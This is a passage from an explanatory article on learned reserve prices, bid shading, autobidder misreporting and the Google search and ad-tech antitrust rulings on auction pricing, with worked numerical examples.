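Their result assumes that advertisers know exactly how the platform's auction works and that the platform never suspects shading. *Adversarial learning for revenue-maximizing auctions* (2019) drops the first assumption. Its strategic bidder knows nothing about the seller's algorithm and finds a good strategy by trial and error against an auction designed by a neural network. With two bidders and two items, the strategic bidder gains 54 percent. An advertiser can also check whether a platform uses its bids against it. *Testing Incentive Compatibility in Display Ad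 Auctions* (2018) develops tests in which a buyer changes its bids slightly to see whether its bids affect its future reserve prices.

### When learning from bids still pays

Learning from bids can raise revenue despite these incentives if the platform is uncertain about the whole market and can learn about it from several advertisers' bids. Kanoria and Nazerzadeh (2014), in *Dynamic Reserve Prices for Repeated Auctions*, first show that if values are independent and regular, a platform that already knows their distribution gains nothing by updating its reserve and should keep Myerson's reserve forever.

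They then suppose that a series of slots is of either a low or a high type, and that the advertisers know which but the platform doesn't. Values average 1 for the low type and 3 for the high type. The platform starts with a reserve of 0.80, the best for the low type. If anybody bids more than 3, it permanently raises the reserve to 2.32, the best for the high type.

In one example, 20 advertisers with fixed values compete across 6,800 auctions, and each bids in about one auction in 20. The platform earns 0.755 per auction with the best constant reserve, 1.05. With the updated reserve, it earns 0.935 if advertisers bid truthfully, which is 23 percent more and close to the 0.938 it could earn if it knew the type.

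Advertisers have little reason to lie because no single advertiser can keep the reserve down. For a high-type slot, about half of them have values above 3. If one of these holds back, the reserve still rises once another bids above 3, usually within a few auctions. Kanoria and Nazerzadeh prove that lying can gain an advertiser at most 0.009 per auction it enters, compared with an average surplus of 0.335. The scheme would fail with only one advertiser, who could keep the reserve at 0.80 by never bidding above 3.

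The learned reserve's effect on welfare depends on the slot's type. Compared with the constant reserve, it excludes fewer advertisers from low-type slots (30 percent instead of 55 percent) but more from high-type slots (20 percent instead of less than 1 percent). If the two types are equally likely, the effects on welfare nearly cancel.

### Prices from other advertisers' bids

A platform can also prevent an advertiser from influencing its own reserve price by calculating that price only from other advertisers' bids. *Incentive-Compatible Learning of Reserve Prices for Repeated Auctions* (Kanoria and Nazerzadeh, 2021) takes this approach. According to *Dynamic Incentive-aware Learning* (Golrezaei, Javanmard and Mirrokni, 2020), this approach can bring revenue as close as the seller likes to that of Myerson's auction, even when advertisers are fully patient.

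The reserves should be lazy because, with eager reserves, an advertiser could bid high to raise a rival's reserve, exclude the rival from later auctions and so pay less.

The cost is that the platform loses what is particular to each advertiser. If A's values are uniform between 0 and 1 and B's between 0 and 2, each one's bids give the right reserve for itself and the wrong one for the other:

| Lazy reserves for A and B | Welfare | Revenue |
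|---|---|---|
| None | 1.08 | 0.42 |
| From the other's bids (1 and 1/2) | 0.90 | 0.42 |
| From its own distribution (1/2 and 1) | 0.90 | 0.60 |

Swapping the reserves shuts A out and adds nothing to revenue. Smaller differences between advertisers do much less harm, because revenue is nearly flat around the best reserve. Kanoria and Nazerzadeh prove that the loss grows with the square of the differences.

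Lazada, an online shopping platform, also describes its reserve prices as independent of the advertiser's own bids. Li (2022), in *Dynamic Reserve Price Design for Lazada Sponsored Search*, explains that the reserves rise when an ad is likely to attract few clicks or sales, so that ads don't displace too many useful search results. The weights in the reserve formula come from records of past auctions, including the advertiser's own bids, but there can be billions of records, so a single advertiser has little effect on the weights.

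### Large markets and deliberate noise

The same logic applies to any reserve that the platform calculates from many advertisers' bids. If the advertiser in the two-round example supplies only 1 percent of the data behind its second-round price, its best first bid is v − 0.01δγ, or 0.796 instead of 0.4. The welfare loss falls to a ten-thousandth of what it was, because it is proportional to the square of the shading.

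*A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Empirical Revenue Maximization Algorithm with Endogenous Sampling* (2020) confirms this for a platform that first runs auctions without a reserve and then charges the price that would have earned the most from the recorded bids. One bidder has little influence on that price if it supplies a small share of the records and the others bid truthfully.

Limiting each advertiser's influence on the predictions may not fully prevent underbidding if underbidding costs the advertiser nothing. Suppose an advertiser values a slot at $1 and knows that its only rival never bids more than 30 cents. It can bid 31 cents without losing anything today. *Incentive-Aware Learning for Large Markets* (2018) shows that a platform can approximately maximise revenue when every bidder is small and manipulation is costly, and that the platform can create this cost itself by perturbing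 the auction. For example, if it occasionally offers the slot at a random price, an advertiser that bids 31 cents will sometimes miss a profitable purchase. The drawback for the platform is that some sales are badly priced.

Platforms can further limit an advertiser's influence by adding noise to the reserve. One way to do this is differential privacy, originally a method for protecting personal data. A common version, the exponential mechanism, picks each possible reserve with a probability proportional to e^(k × past revenue), where a smaller k means more noise.

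Suppose one reserve would have earned $1,000 from past bids and another $800, and k is 0.01 per dollar. The platform picks the better reserve 88 percent of the time and gives up about $24 on average, or 2.4 percent of the $1,000. If an advertiser can change either revenue figure by at most $5, it can change the probability that either reserve is chosen by a factor of at most about 1.1. A large advertiser that could change the figures by $200 would have far more influence, and adding enough noise to prevent that would make the choice of reserve nearly random.

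*Learning Optimal Reserve Price against Non-myopic Bidders* (2018) uses techniques of this kind to keep bids close to values, though advertisers may still bid slightly below their values. Its guarantee requires either impatient bidders or a market where each bidder appears in a small fraction of the auctions. It also requires a lot of data. Halving the guaranteed loss raises the minimum number of items sold per round about eightfold and the minimum total over all rounds about 23-fold.

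### Slower updates and less detailed data

None of these methods suits a platform that wants a different reserve for each advertiser and each kind of ad opportunity. Golrezaei, Javanmard and Mirrokni study that case using a model in which an advertiser's value is a weighted sum of the opportunity's features, such as the user's location, plus random noise. The platform has to learn the weights, and because they differ by advertiser, it can't rely on other advertisers' bids.

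Their method makes shading less attractive in two ways. The first is to delay the effect of a bid on later prices. The platform updates its estimates only at the start of each learning period, using data from the period before, and each period is twice as long as the last. After a million auctions it has updated about 20 times. In the two-round example, if the first bid affected the price three rounds later instead of one, the advertiser would weight the later payoff by δ³ instead of δ. It would then bid 0.7 instead of 0.4, and the welfare loss would fall from 0.08 to 0.005.

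The second is that the platform learns only from who won and at what price, not from the bids themselves. A lower bid then affects future reserves only if it makes the advertiser lose an auction it would have won, so advertisers can no longer lower their reserves without losing some of these auctions.

This robustness slows learning. If the platform knows the distribution of the noise, its total revenue loss grows only with the squared logarithm of the number of auctions. If it has to learn the distribution, the loss grows roughly with the square root of that number, or with its two-thirds power if the distribution keeps changing. In that last case, Golrezaei and colleagues also measure the loss against a less demanding benchmark, because no platform could learn a changing distribution exactly.

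The extra loss from strategic bidding still depends heavily on the advertiser's patience. It is proportional to 1/(log δ)², so it is about 110 times as large for δ = 0.99 as for δ = 0.9. The method gives no useful guarantee for an advertiser that cares equally about all future auctions.

### How much revenue costs in incentives

For patient advertisers in small markets, Deng, Lahaie and colleagues measure the trade-off instead of trying to eliminate it. They use an index from *A Data-Driven Metric of Incentive Compatibility* (2020). The index equals 1 if an advertiser can't gain by slightly scaling all its bids up or down, and 0 for a first-price auction. A lower value means a stronger incentive to shade bids.

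Suppose the platform collects bids without a reserve in one stage and sets a reserve from them in the next. If scaling all bids by some factor scales the reserve by the same factor, then

index = 1 − (revenue from sales at the reserve price) / (value the advertiser wins in the first stage).

If an advertiser lowers all its bids by 1 percent, it loses almost no profit in the first stage, because the auctions it no longer wins were barely profitable. Its reserve then falls by 1 percent, which saves it 1 percent of what it would have paid at the reserve price. The incentive to shade therefore grows in proportion to the revenue the reserve earns.

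For a single advertiser whose value is uniformly distributed between 0 and 1, the best reserve price is 1/2, which earns 1/4 on average. The first-stage value is 1/2, and the index is 0.5. With an identical rival and lazy reserves, the index rises to 0.625 because the rival's bid often sets the price.

Deng and colleagues find that some randomised reserves do better than this formula. Suppose a high reserve would have earned $2 from past bids and a low one $1. The exponential mechanism with k = 1 picks the high reserve 73 percent of the time. If the advertiser halves its bids, both revenue figures halve, so the difference between them shrinks and the probability of picking the high reserve falls to 62 percent. The advertiser gets lower reserves and is also more likely to get the lower of the two.

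If the platform instead weights each reserve by e^(−2/revenue), it still picks the high reserve 73 percent of the time, but halving the bids raises this to 88 percent. This increase partly offsets the advertiser's gain from shading, but only if higher reserves tend to earn more. With other value distributions, the exponential mechanism does better, and an extreme formula can give advertisers a reason to bid above their values.

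They tested these rules on more than 100,000 auctions from a major display exchange, using one bidder's bids from one day to set reserves for the next day. At the same revenue, the exponential mechanism created the strongest incentive to shade, and formulas like the second one created the weakest. The test simulated second-price auctions with bids from a first-price exchange. It kept all bids fixed, so it measured the incentive to shade but not how advertisers would respond.

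### Misreporting to an autobidder

An advertiser that leaves the bidding to an autobidder might still gain by reporting a false budget or target. *Incentive Compatibility in the Auto-bidding World* (Alimohammadi, Mehta and Perlroth, 2023) shows that either kind of false report can benefit the advertiser in both first-price and second-price auctions.

In one example, advertisers A and B have budgets of $20 and $49, and each wants as much value as its budget allows. The platform sells four searches by second-price auction.

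| Search | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Value to A | $2.10 | $40 | $30 | $20 |
| Value to B | $1 | $20 | $25 | $100 |

If A reports its true budget, the autobidders may settle at multipliers of 0.7 for A and 0.91 for B. A then wins searches 1 and 2 for $19.11 and can't afford search 3. If A reports a budget of $10, they may settle at 1 for A and about 0.22 for B, and A wins searches 1, 2 and 3.

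| A's reported budget | A's value | A's payment | Welfare | Revenue |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $20 | $42.10 | $19.11 | $167.10 | $54.11 |
| $10 | $72.10 | $10.00 | $172.10 | $30.00 |

A gets more value for less money, and revenue falls by 45 percent. Welfare rises slightly because search 3 is worth more to A than to B. B doesn't win it back because that would bring its spending to $50, just over its budget.

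The gain depends on which outcome the autobidders reach. If A reports its true budget, they could also reach the outcome in which A wins three searches, so reporting a lower budget helps A only compared with the worse outcome. Whether an auction counts as truthful can therefore depend on which outcome advertisers are assumed to expect. *Risk-Averse and Optimistic Advertiser Incentive Compatibility in Auto-bidding* (2025) examines truthfulness for advertisers with cautious or hopeful expectations.

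Alimohammadi and colleagues also study a model with a very large number of tiny searches. In equilibrium, each advertiser wins the searches it values most relative to its rival, and the two budgets or targets determine the cut-off. An advertiser can gain by misreporting when a higher budget or target would shift the cut-off so that it wins fewer searches. With two advertisers, this can't happen if their values for different searches are closely enough aligned, which suggests that the incentive to misreport is weak when competition is strong on every search. Any auction, including a randomised one, can reward misreporting if it is truthful for profit-maximising bidders, treats bidders equally and ignores the overall scale of bids.

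The exception is a first-price auction in which each autobidder multiplies all its values by one number. Reporting the true budget or target is then always best, but an advertiser may be able to gain by splitting its campaign. In the earlier example with two slots, A could run one campaign with a very low target for slot 1 and another with a very high target for slot 2. This would in effect let A set each bid separately, so it could again take slot 2 from B and lower welfare from $2 to $1.10.

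Advertisers using some autobidders report a value per click or per sale. If an advertiser reports a value of $8 for a sale worth $10, an autobidder that may spend up to the reported value behaves as if the target were 20 percent lower, so the results on targets apply. Reporting false values for only some kinds of sale works more like splitting a campaign.

An advertiser can also gain by misreporting its value when its bidding software learns slowly. *Strategically-Robust Learning Algorithms for Bidding in First-Price Auctions* (2024) gives an example in which a seller lowers its reserve price from 1/4 to 1/8 halfway through a series of auctions. A common type of algorithm reacts too slowly to the change because it relies on average past results, and the advertiser can gain by giving it a false value. The seller has a reason to lower the reserve this way, because doing so also earns it the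 most revenue from such an algorithm. The paper's own algorithm adjusts quickly, which removes the advertiser's reason to misreport.

### Guarantees that take the predictions as given

The welfare and revenue guarantees for predicted reserves and boosts assume that the accuracy of the predictions is known. In a footnote, *Robust Auction Design in the Auto-bidding World* leaves how a platform learns those predictions outside its model, and suggests incentive-aware learning as a possible way to limit manipulation. The guarantees hold for any predictions the platform learns, but those predictions may be much less accurate than the platform believes.

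Suppose a model predicts between 90 and 100 percent of each advertiser's usual bid, and the platform infers that γ = 0.9. VCG with reserves would then guarantee 91 percent of the maximum welfare and 90 percent of the maximum revenue. But if the advertisers in the training data bid only 60 percent of their values, the predictions lie between 54 and 60 percent of value. The true γ is 0.54, and the guarantees fall to 68 and 54 percent. The platform could scale the predictions back up if it knew how much each advertiser shaded its bids, but too large a correction for some advertisers would push their reserves above their values.

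Autobidders in second-price auctions often bid above value, which causes the opposite error. If an autobidder's multiplier is 1.5, the same model predicts 135 to 150 percent of value, and the guarantee for reserves no longer applies. The platform can avoid this by calculating values from the advertiser's target and the predicted chance of a sale instead of from bids.

The welfare guarantee then depends on advertisers reporting their true targets. If an advertiser with a true target of $10 per sale reports $8, a reserve at 90 percent of its reported value is only 72 percent of its true value. The autobidder also limits average spending to $8 per sale, so the guarantee now applies to welfare measured by reported values. A slot worth $1 to this advertiser counts as 80 cents. If a truthful rival values the slot at 90 cents, the auction can give it to the rival, which maximises reported welfare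 but loses 10 cents of true welfare.

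## Google's auction pricing in court

An advertiser can adjust to a new pricing rule only if it notices the change. After a trial, Judge Amit Mehta of the US District Court for the District of Columbia (2024) found that Google had for years adjusted its search auction in ways that raised prices, and that advertisers mostly hadn't noticed. He ruled that Google had illegally maintained its monopolies in search and search text ads.

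Google broke the law by making exclusive contracts that made it the default search engine on phones and browsers. Mehta treated the price increases as evidence of what the monopoly let Google do, and did not hold that any pricing rule was illegal in itself.

### Squashing

Google's staff called the adjustable parts of the auction "pricing knobs". In trial slides from the US Department of Justice, Google's chief economist, Hal Varian, agrees that a monopolist could influence an auction's outcome by changing its algorithm: "If he changes the algorithm, you get a different answer." Mehta's findings establish what Google did with its own auction, but Varian's answer doesn't, because he was asked about monopolists in general.

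One of the knobs, squashing, reduces the weight of predicted click rates in the ranking. This brings the scores of ads with low and high predicted click rates closer together, so the leading advertiser has to pay more to stay ahead.

Economists usually model squashing with the score

bid × (predicted click rate)^α,

where α lies between 0 and 1. With α = 1 this is the ordinary ranking, and with α = 0 the click rate doesn't count at all. Google's own formula has more parts, but the model captures the effect on prices.

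Suppose ad A has a bid of $4 and a predicted click rate of 9 percent, and ad B has a bid of $3 and a predicted click rate of 4 percent. The ordinary ranking multiplies bid by predicted click rate, so A scores 36 cents and B scores 12 cents. A wins and pays $1.33 per click, the lowest bid that would have matched B's score.

Setting α to 1/2 replaces each click rate with its square root. The square roots of 0.09 and 0.04 are 0.3 and 0.2, so A scores 1.2 and B scores 0.6. A still wins, but it needs a bid of $2 to match B. Its price has risen by 50 percent, although neither advertiser changed its bid and users see the same ad.

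As long as A wins, its price per click is

B's bid × (B's click rate / A's click rate)^α.

The ratio of click rates is below 1, so a lower α raises the price. But squashing doesn't always help the platform. In the table, A's bid stays at $4 and B's varies. Welfare and revenue are in cents per showing, with welfare calculated as if both advertisers bid their values.

| B's bid | Ordinary ranking | Welfare, revenue | With squashing | Welfare, revenue |
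|---|---|---|---|---|
| $3 | A wins, pays $1.33 | 36, 12 | A wins, pays $2.00 | 36, 18 |
| $5 | A wins, pays $2.22 | 36, 20 | A wins, pays $3.33 | 36, 30 |
| $7 | A wins, pays $3.11 | 36, 28 | B wins, pays $6.00 | 28, 24 |
| $10 | B wins, pays $9.00 | 40, 36 | B wins, pays $6.00 | 40, 24 |

Squashing raises revenue when the ad with the higher click rate is well ahead. When B bids $7, squashing gives the slot to the less valuable ad, which lowers welfare and revenue. When B bids $10, B would win anyway, and squashing only lowers the price B pays. A platform therefore gains from squashing if its most clickable ads usually win by a wide margin, which is when a second-price auction leaves the winner the most surplus. Myerson's optimal auction handicaps strong bidders for a similar reason.

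Squashing gives less weight to the click predictions the platform already has, so it needs no new ones. Blurring those predictions can similarly raise revenue when competition is thin. Squashing also gives advertisers less reason to improve their ads. Doubling an ad's click rate halves its price per click in the ordinary ranking, but lowers it by only 29 percent when α = 1/2.

### Format pricing, random swaps and broader matching

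Format pricing makes an advertiser pay more when its ad appears in a larger format, for example with extra links below the headline. Under a plain second-price rule, the platform earns nothing more from these extras. Suppose the runner-up's score is 9 cents, and extra links raise the winner's click rate from 5 to 6 percent. The winner's price falls from $1.80 to $1.50 per click, and the platform still collects 9 cents per showing. If the platform keeps the price at $1.80, it collects 10.8 cents per showing. The advertiser gets a fifth more clicks at the old price, so it may be better off than without the links.

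A third knob, which Google called a randomised generalised second-price auction, can randomly swap two ads with similar scores. An advertiser who wants to be sure of the higher position therefore has to bid well above its rival.

Suppose two ads have equal click rates, and the platform picks one at random unless the higher bid is at least 25 percent above the lower. If the bids are $4.50 and $4, each ad wins half the time. In a truthful version of this auction, the winner pays $3.20 or $3.60 per click, depending on which ad wins. The platform averages $3.40, less than the $4 it would earn if the higher bidder always won. If the first advertiser raises its bid above $5, it always wins and pays $4.10. The platform therefore gains in this version only if advertisers respond by bidding more. Theorists have studied a similar use of random selection as a way to improve welfare with autobidders,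 so randomness in an auction isn't by itself a sign of overcharging.

Google also brought more bidders into each auction by removing a keyword option in 2014. Until then, advertisers could restrict a keyword to searches that matched it exactly or with minor grammatical variations. In the US District Court for the District of Columbia's *Memorandum Opinion* (2025), Mehta repeats the earlier finding that this "thickening" of the auctions raised prices and Google's revenue.

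An additional bidder who wants the slot usually raises both welfare and revenue, but adding an advertiser who would have opted out can raise revenue while lowering welfare. Suppose a shoe shop bids $5 for "running shoes", and broader matching enters it in an auction for "shoe repair", where a click is worth only $1 to it. Two repair shops bid $3 and $2, and all three ads have the same click rate. The shoe shop wins and pays $3. Revenue per click rises from $2 to $3, but welfare falls from $3 to $1.

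| Change | What the platform predicts | How it raises prices |
|---|---|---|
| Squashing | Click rates | Brings the runner-up's score closer to the winner's |
| Format pricing | Extra clicks from a larger ad | Charges for those clicks |
| Random swaps | Click rates, as part of the score | Rewards bids far above the runner-up's |
| Broader matching | Whether a search suits a keyword | Adds bidders |
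| A higher general reserve | Nothing about individual advertisers | Sets a minimum price |

None of these changes requires an estimate of what a particular advertiser would pay, so they are more like click prediction and ordinary price setting than like the personalised reserves and boosts that theorists have studied.

### Increases small enough to pass as noise

Jerry Dischler, then head of Google's ads business, testified in 2023 that auction changes could raise prices by about 5 percent for the typical advertiser, and perhaps 10 percent for some searches. He also said that Google tended not to tell advertisers about pricing changes.

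Mehta found that Google deliberately raised prices in small steps so that each increase would look like an ordinary fluctuation in the auction. Summarising the earlier findings in his September 2025 opinion, he wrote that Google "took care to avoid blowback from advertisers".

Small price increases are hard for an advertiser to detect. Suppose its average price per click typically varies by 5 percent from week to week for unrelated reasons, and Google raises it by 2 percent. If the weekly variations are independent, the advertiser needs about 50 weeks of data before the change and 50 weeks after it for the increase to be twice its standard error. By then, its competitors, its ads and seasonal demand will have changed too. Yet four such increases would together raise the price by 8.2 percent.

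Advertisers also lack the data to trace the cause. Their witnesses described search ad pricing as a "black box". In 2020 Google began giving advertisers less information about searches that brought few clicks, citing privacy.

Google argued that its ads had improved, so a higher price per click didn't mean advertisers were getting worse value. Better targeting can make each click worth more, and a larger ad format may bring more sales. But squashing in the two-ad example raises A's price without changing the ad, the user or the value of the click. Mehta concluded that Google had used its auction to raise prices without fear of losing advertisers, and that it didn't consider rivals' prices when doing so.

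A 5 percent price increase raises revenue unless the platform loses more than 4.8 percent of its paid clicks. Advertisers could respond by lowering their bids or moving their budgets to another search engine. The court found that they divide their spending between search engines largely in proportion to market share, which suggests that few would leave Google over a small increase. The finding is weaker evidence of how many advertisers lowered their Google bids.

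### The order to disclose auction changes

In September 2025, Mehta ordered Google to disclose material changes to its search ad auction. The aim was to stop Google from continuing to raise prices secretly and to let advertisers adapt their bidding. The plaintiffs' marketing expert, Kinshuk Jerath, had testified that advertisers base their strategies on the auction rules they know about and respond when those rules change.

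Google objected that the order was unnecessary and burdensome and might reveal trade secrets. The plaintiffs had asked for a monthly report of every change, which a Google executive said could mean thousands of disclosures a year. Mehta narrowed the order to changes that meet certain criteria. The criteria should focus on full launches, or on changes that Google expects to raise the typical advertiser's price by more than some threshold.

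The choice of threshold matters because Google's past increases were small. If the threshold were 5 percent and applied to each change separately, Google could make the four 2 percent changes above without reporting any of them on that ground. Counting related changes together would prevent this.

The *Final Judgment* (2025) of the US District Court for the District of Columbia, filed in December, leaves the details to a later proposal from the plaintiffs, informed by a five-person technical committee. Google must then report the changes that meet the criteria and, for each one, either show its public disclosure or explain why none is necessary. The plaintiffs can challenge disclosures they consider inadequate. Google need not report experiments, which it usually runs on a fraction of its search ads, but it must disclose auction changes that result from them.

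The committee will be able to see much more than advertisers can. In a second *Memorandum Opinion* (2025), issued with the judgment, the court adopted the plaintiffs' proposal to give the committee access to Google's source code and algorithms. Google's draft had no such provision. The committee can study how a change affects rankings and prices, but its reports are confidential and its members may not speak publicly about its work.

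Mehta refused several other requests from the plaintiffs. Google doesn't have to give advertisers separate data for each time an ad appears, because the plaintiffs hadn't shown that this would increase competition. It also doesn't have to restore exact matching. More than ten years had passed since the change, and a Google executive testified that autobidding had largely removed the need for it. For example, an autobidder could bid only $1 for the shoe shop on "shoe repair" if it predicted that few of those clicks would lead to a sale. Jerath replied that exact matching was still useful, because keywords determine which searches an ad enters, while autobidding mainly determines the bid.

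The judgment also requires Google to supply search ads to qualifying competitors, who can show them beside their own search results. Google generally doesn't have to let these competitors set a minimum price per click, so they may be unable to use reserves on these ads.

The government and Google have both appealed. The government wants the appeals court to reverse the decision that lets Google keep sharing search ad revenue with Apple and others, according to MediaPost's *Google Search Remedies Too Weak, Feds Tell Appeals Court* (2026). Google wants the court to overturn the monopoly ruling, arguing that it competed on the merits, according to MediaPost's *Google Pushes Court To Scuttle Search Monopoly Verdict* (2026). They jointly asked for a hearing as early as 9 December 2026, according to Law360's *DOJ, Google Want DC Circ. 'Priority' For Search Appeal*. They also disagree about how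 to carry out the existing order, and Google accuses the government of seeking measures that go beyond it, according to Law360's *Google Says DOJ Overreaching With Proposed Antitrust Fixes*.

### Floors set from a buyer's own bids

Complaints about Google's display business describe conduct much closer to predicting bidders' values. Google runs software on both sides of this market. Large advertisers bid through its buying tool, now called Display & Video 360. Publishers manage their ad space through its ad server. Its exchange, AdX, runs auctions between advertisers and publishers.

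Texas and other states allege that in 2015 Google introduced Reserve Price Optimization on AdX. The program used each buyer's past bids to set a minimum price for that buyer. AdX still ran second-price auctions at the time, so buyers had reason to believe they could safely bid their full values.

Suppose a buyer bids its true value of $10 per thousand impressions, and the next-highest bid is $4. In a plain second-price auction, the buyer pays $4. If the exchange has learned that this buyer usually bids about $10 and sets a floor of $8 for it, the buyer pays $8, and its surplus drops from $6 to $2. At AdX's typical 20 percent commission, Google gets 80 cents of the additional $4 and the publisher gets $3.20.

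The states allege that Google concealed the program, so buyers kept bidding as if their bids had no effect on their later prices. Google did announce a feature called optimised pricing in 2016, which it presented as automating the floor adjustments publishers already made, but the states argue that buyers never received a proper explanation. Their complaint is as much about the secrecy as about the floors. The program would probably have earned less if Google had announced it openly, because buyers would have shaded their bids to lower the floors they faced later.

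### Project Poirot

Google's buying tool had the opposite problem, because some other exchanges had also stopped running plain second-price auctions. Under Project Poirot, which began in 2017, the tool looked for exchanges that departed from second-price rules and lowered its bids to them.

This can benefit advertisers. Suppose an impression is worth $10 to an advertiser, and the highest rival bid is uniform between $0 and $10. On a first-price exchange, a $10 bid leaves the advertiser no surplus, while a $5 bid leaves an average of $2.50. Google defends Poirot on these grounds, saying it protected advertisers from exchanges that had changed their rules.

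The US Justice Department's complaint alleges that Google shaded advertisers' bids on other exchanges but not on its own, AdX. If AdX was using past bids to set price floors, it wasn't running a plain second-price auction either, and advertisers had a reason to shade their bids there too.

The combination could move sales to AdX. Suppose a publisher offers the same impression through AdX and through a rival exchange with first-price rules, and no other buyer bids more than $4. The tool bids $5 on the rival exchange and $10 on AdX, where the advertiser's floor is $8. Before commissions, the rival exchange offers the publisher $5 and AdX offers $8, so the publisher sells through AdX. The same advertiser wins either way, so welfare doesn't change. But the advertiser pays $3 more than it would have on the rival exchange, and Google's exchange earns the commission instead of the rival exchange.

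### The ruling on display ads

In April 2025, Judge Leonie Brinkema ruled in the Justice Department's case that Google had illegally monopolised the markets for publishers' ad servers and for ad exchanges, and had illegally tied the two products together. She rejected the plaintiffs' claim of a third monopoly, according to the US District Court for the Eastern District of Virginia's *Memorandum Opinion* (2025).

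The accounts of Reserve Price Optimization and Poirot above come from complaints. *A Deep Dive into the Antitrust Remedies that Spared Google's Ad Tech* (Montoya, 2026) singles out three auction policies from the ruling: First Look, Last Look and Unified Pricing Rules.

First Look gave AdX the chance to buy an impression before other exchanges could compete for it in real time. Last Look let AdX see the best price from competing exchanges before it made its own offer, so it didn't need to predict their bids. Suppose a buyer on another exchange values an impression at $3 and bids $2 to leave itself some profit. A buyer on AdX who values it at $2.50 can then win for $2.01. The publisher gets one cent more than if the other buyer had won, but welfare is 50 cents lower.

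Unified Pricing Rules, introduced in 2019, stopped publishers from setting higher floors for AdX than for other exchanges, even if they expected AdX's buyers to pay more. Publishers lost a form of the personalised reserve that, according to the states, Google had been using on their behalf. Montoya writes that such policies led to overcharges for publishers and gave Google full control over how publishers priced their ad space.

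The government wanted Google to sell AdX and its ad server, but in September 2026 Brinkema ordered changes to Google's conduct instead. The US Department of Justice's *Department of Justice Again Wins Substantial Relief Against Google* (2026) highlights a requirement that Google integrate its products closely with competitors'. Rijo (2026) reports in *DOJ loses AdX divestiture bid as Brinkema accepts behavioral remedies* that Google doesn't have to publish the code its ad server uses to choose between bids.

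The two sides then submitted competing drafts of the final judgment. According to *DOJ seeks 6 months, Google 12, to open its ad exchange to rivals* (Rijo, 2026), they disagreed in October about how soon Google must open AdX, what powers a monitor should have and who should get access to data. Under Google's wording, publishers outside the United States could wait up to 24 months. The order's effect will depend partly on these terms. If it brings more bidders into each publisher's auction, publishers should earn more even without better price floors.

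Publishers are also suing Google for damages in New York. Google wants to postpone that trial until it has appealed the Virginia ruling, but the publishers oppose the delay (Law360, *Daily Mail, Publishers Fight Google's 'Multi-Year Delay'*).

### Evidence on welfare and bids

The search case provides good evidence that auction changes raised prices and that Google profited from them, but it doesn't provide an estimate of welfare. A court deciding whether a company has monopoly power asks whether it could raise prices profitably, which can be true whether or not the slots went to the advertisers who valued them most. In the squashing example, squashing raises the price by 50 percent without changing welfare when B bids $3, but lowers both revenue and welfare when B bids $7. To tell how often each case occurs, an economist would need bids and click rates from many auctions, and some evidence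 that the bids matched advertisers' values.

Bidders' responses are even harder to infer from the records. Advertisers who don't notice a price increase can still respond to it, because a higher average cost may lead them to cut their bids or run out of budget sooner. Autobidders lower their bids when costs rise, so the same price increase may raise revenue by less today than it did when more advertisers set their own bids.

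Google could answer part of this with its experiments. It routinely tests auction changes on a fraction of searches, so it can directly compare the old rule with the new one. These tests measure the immediate effect on prices and clicks fairly well but, like small tests of reserve prices, tend to miss how advertisers would respond to a full launch.
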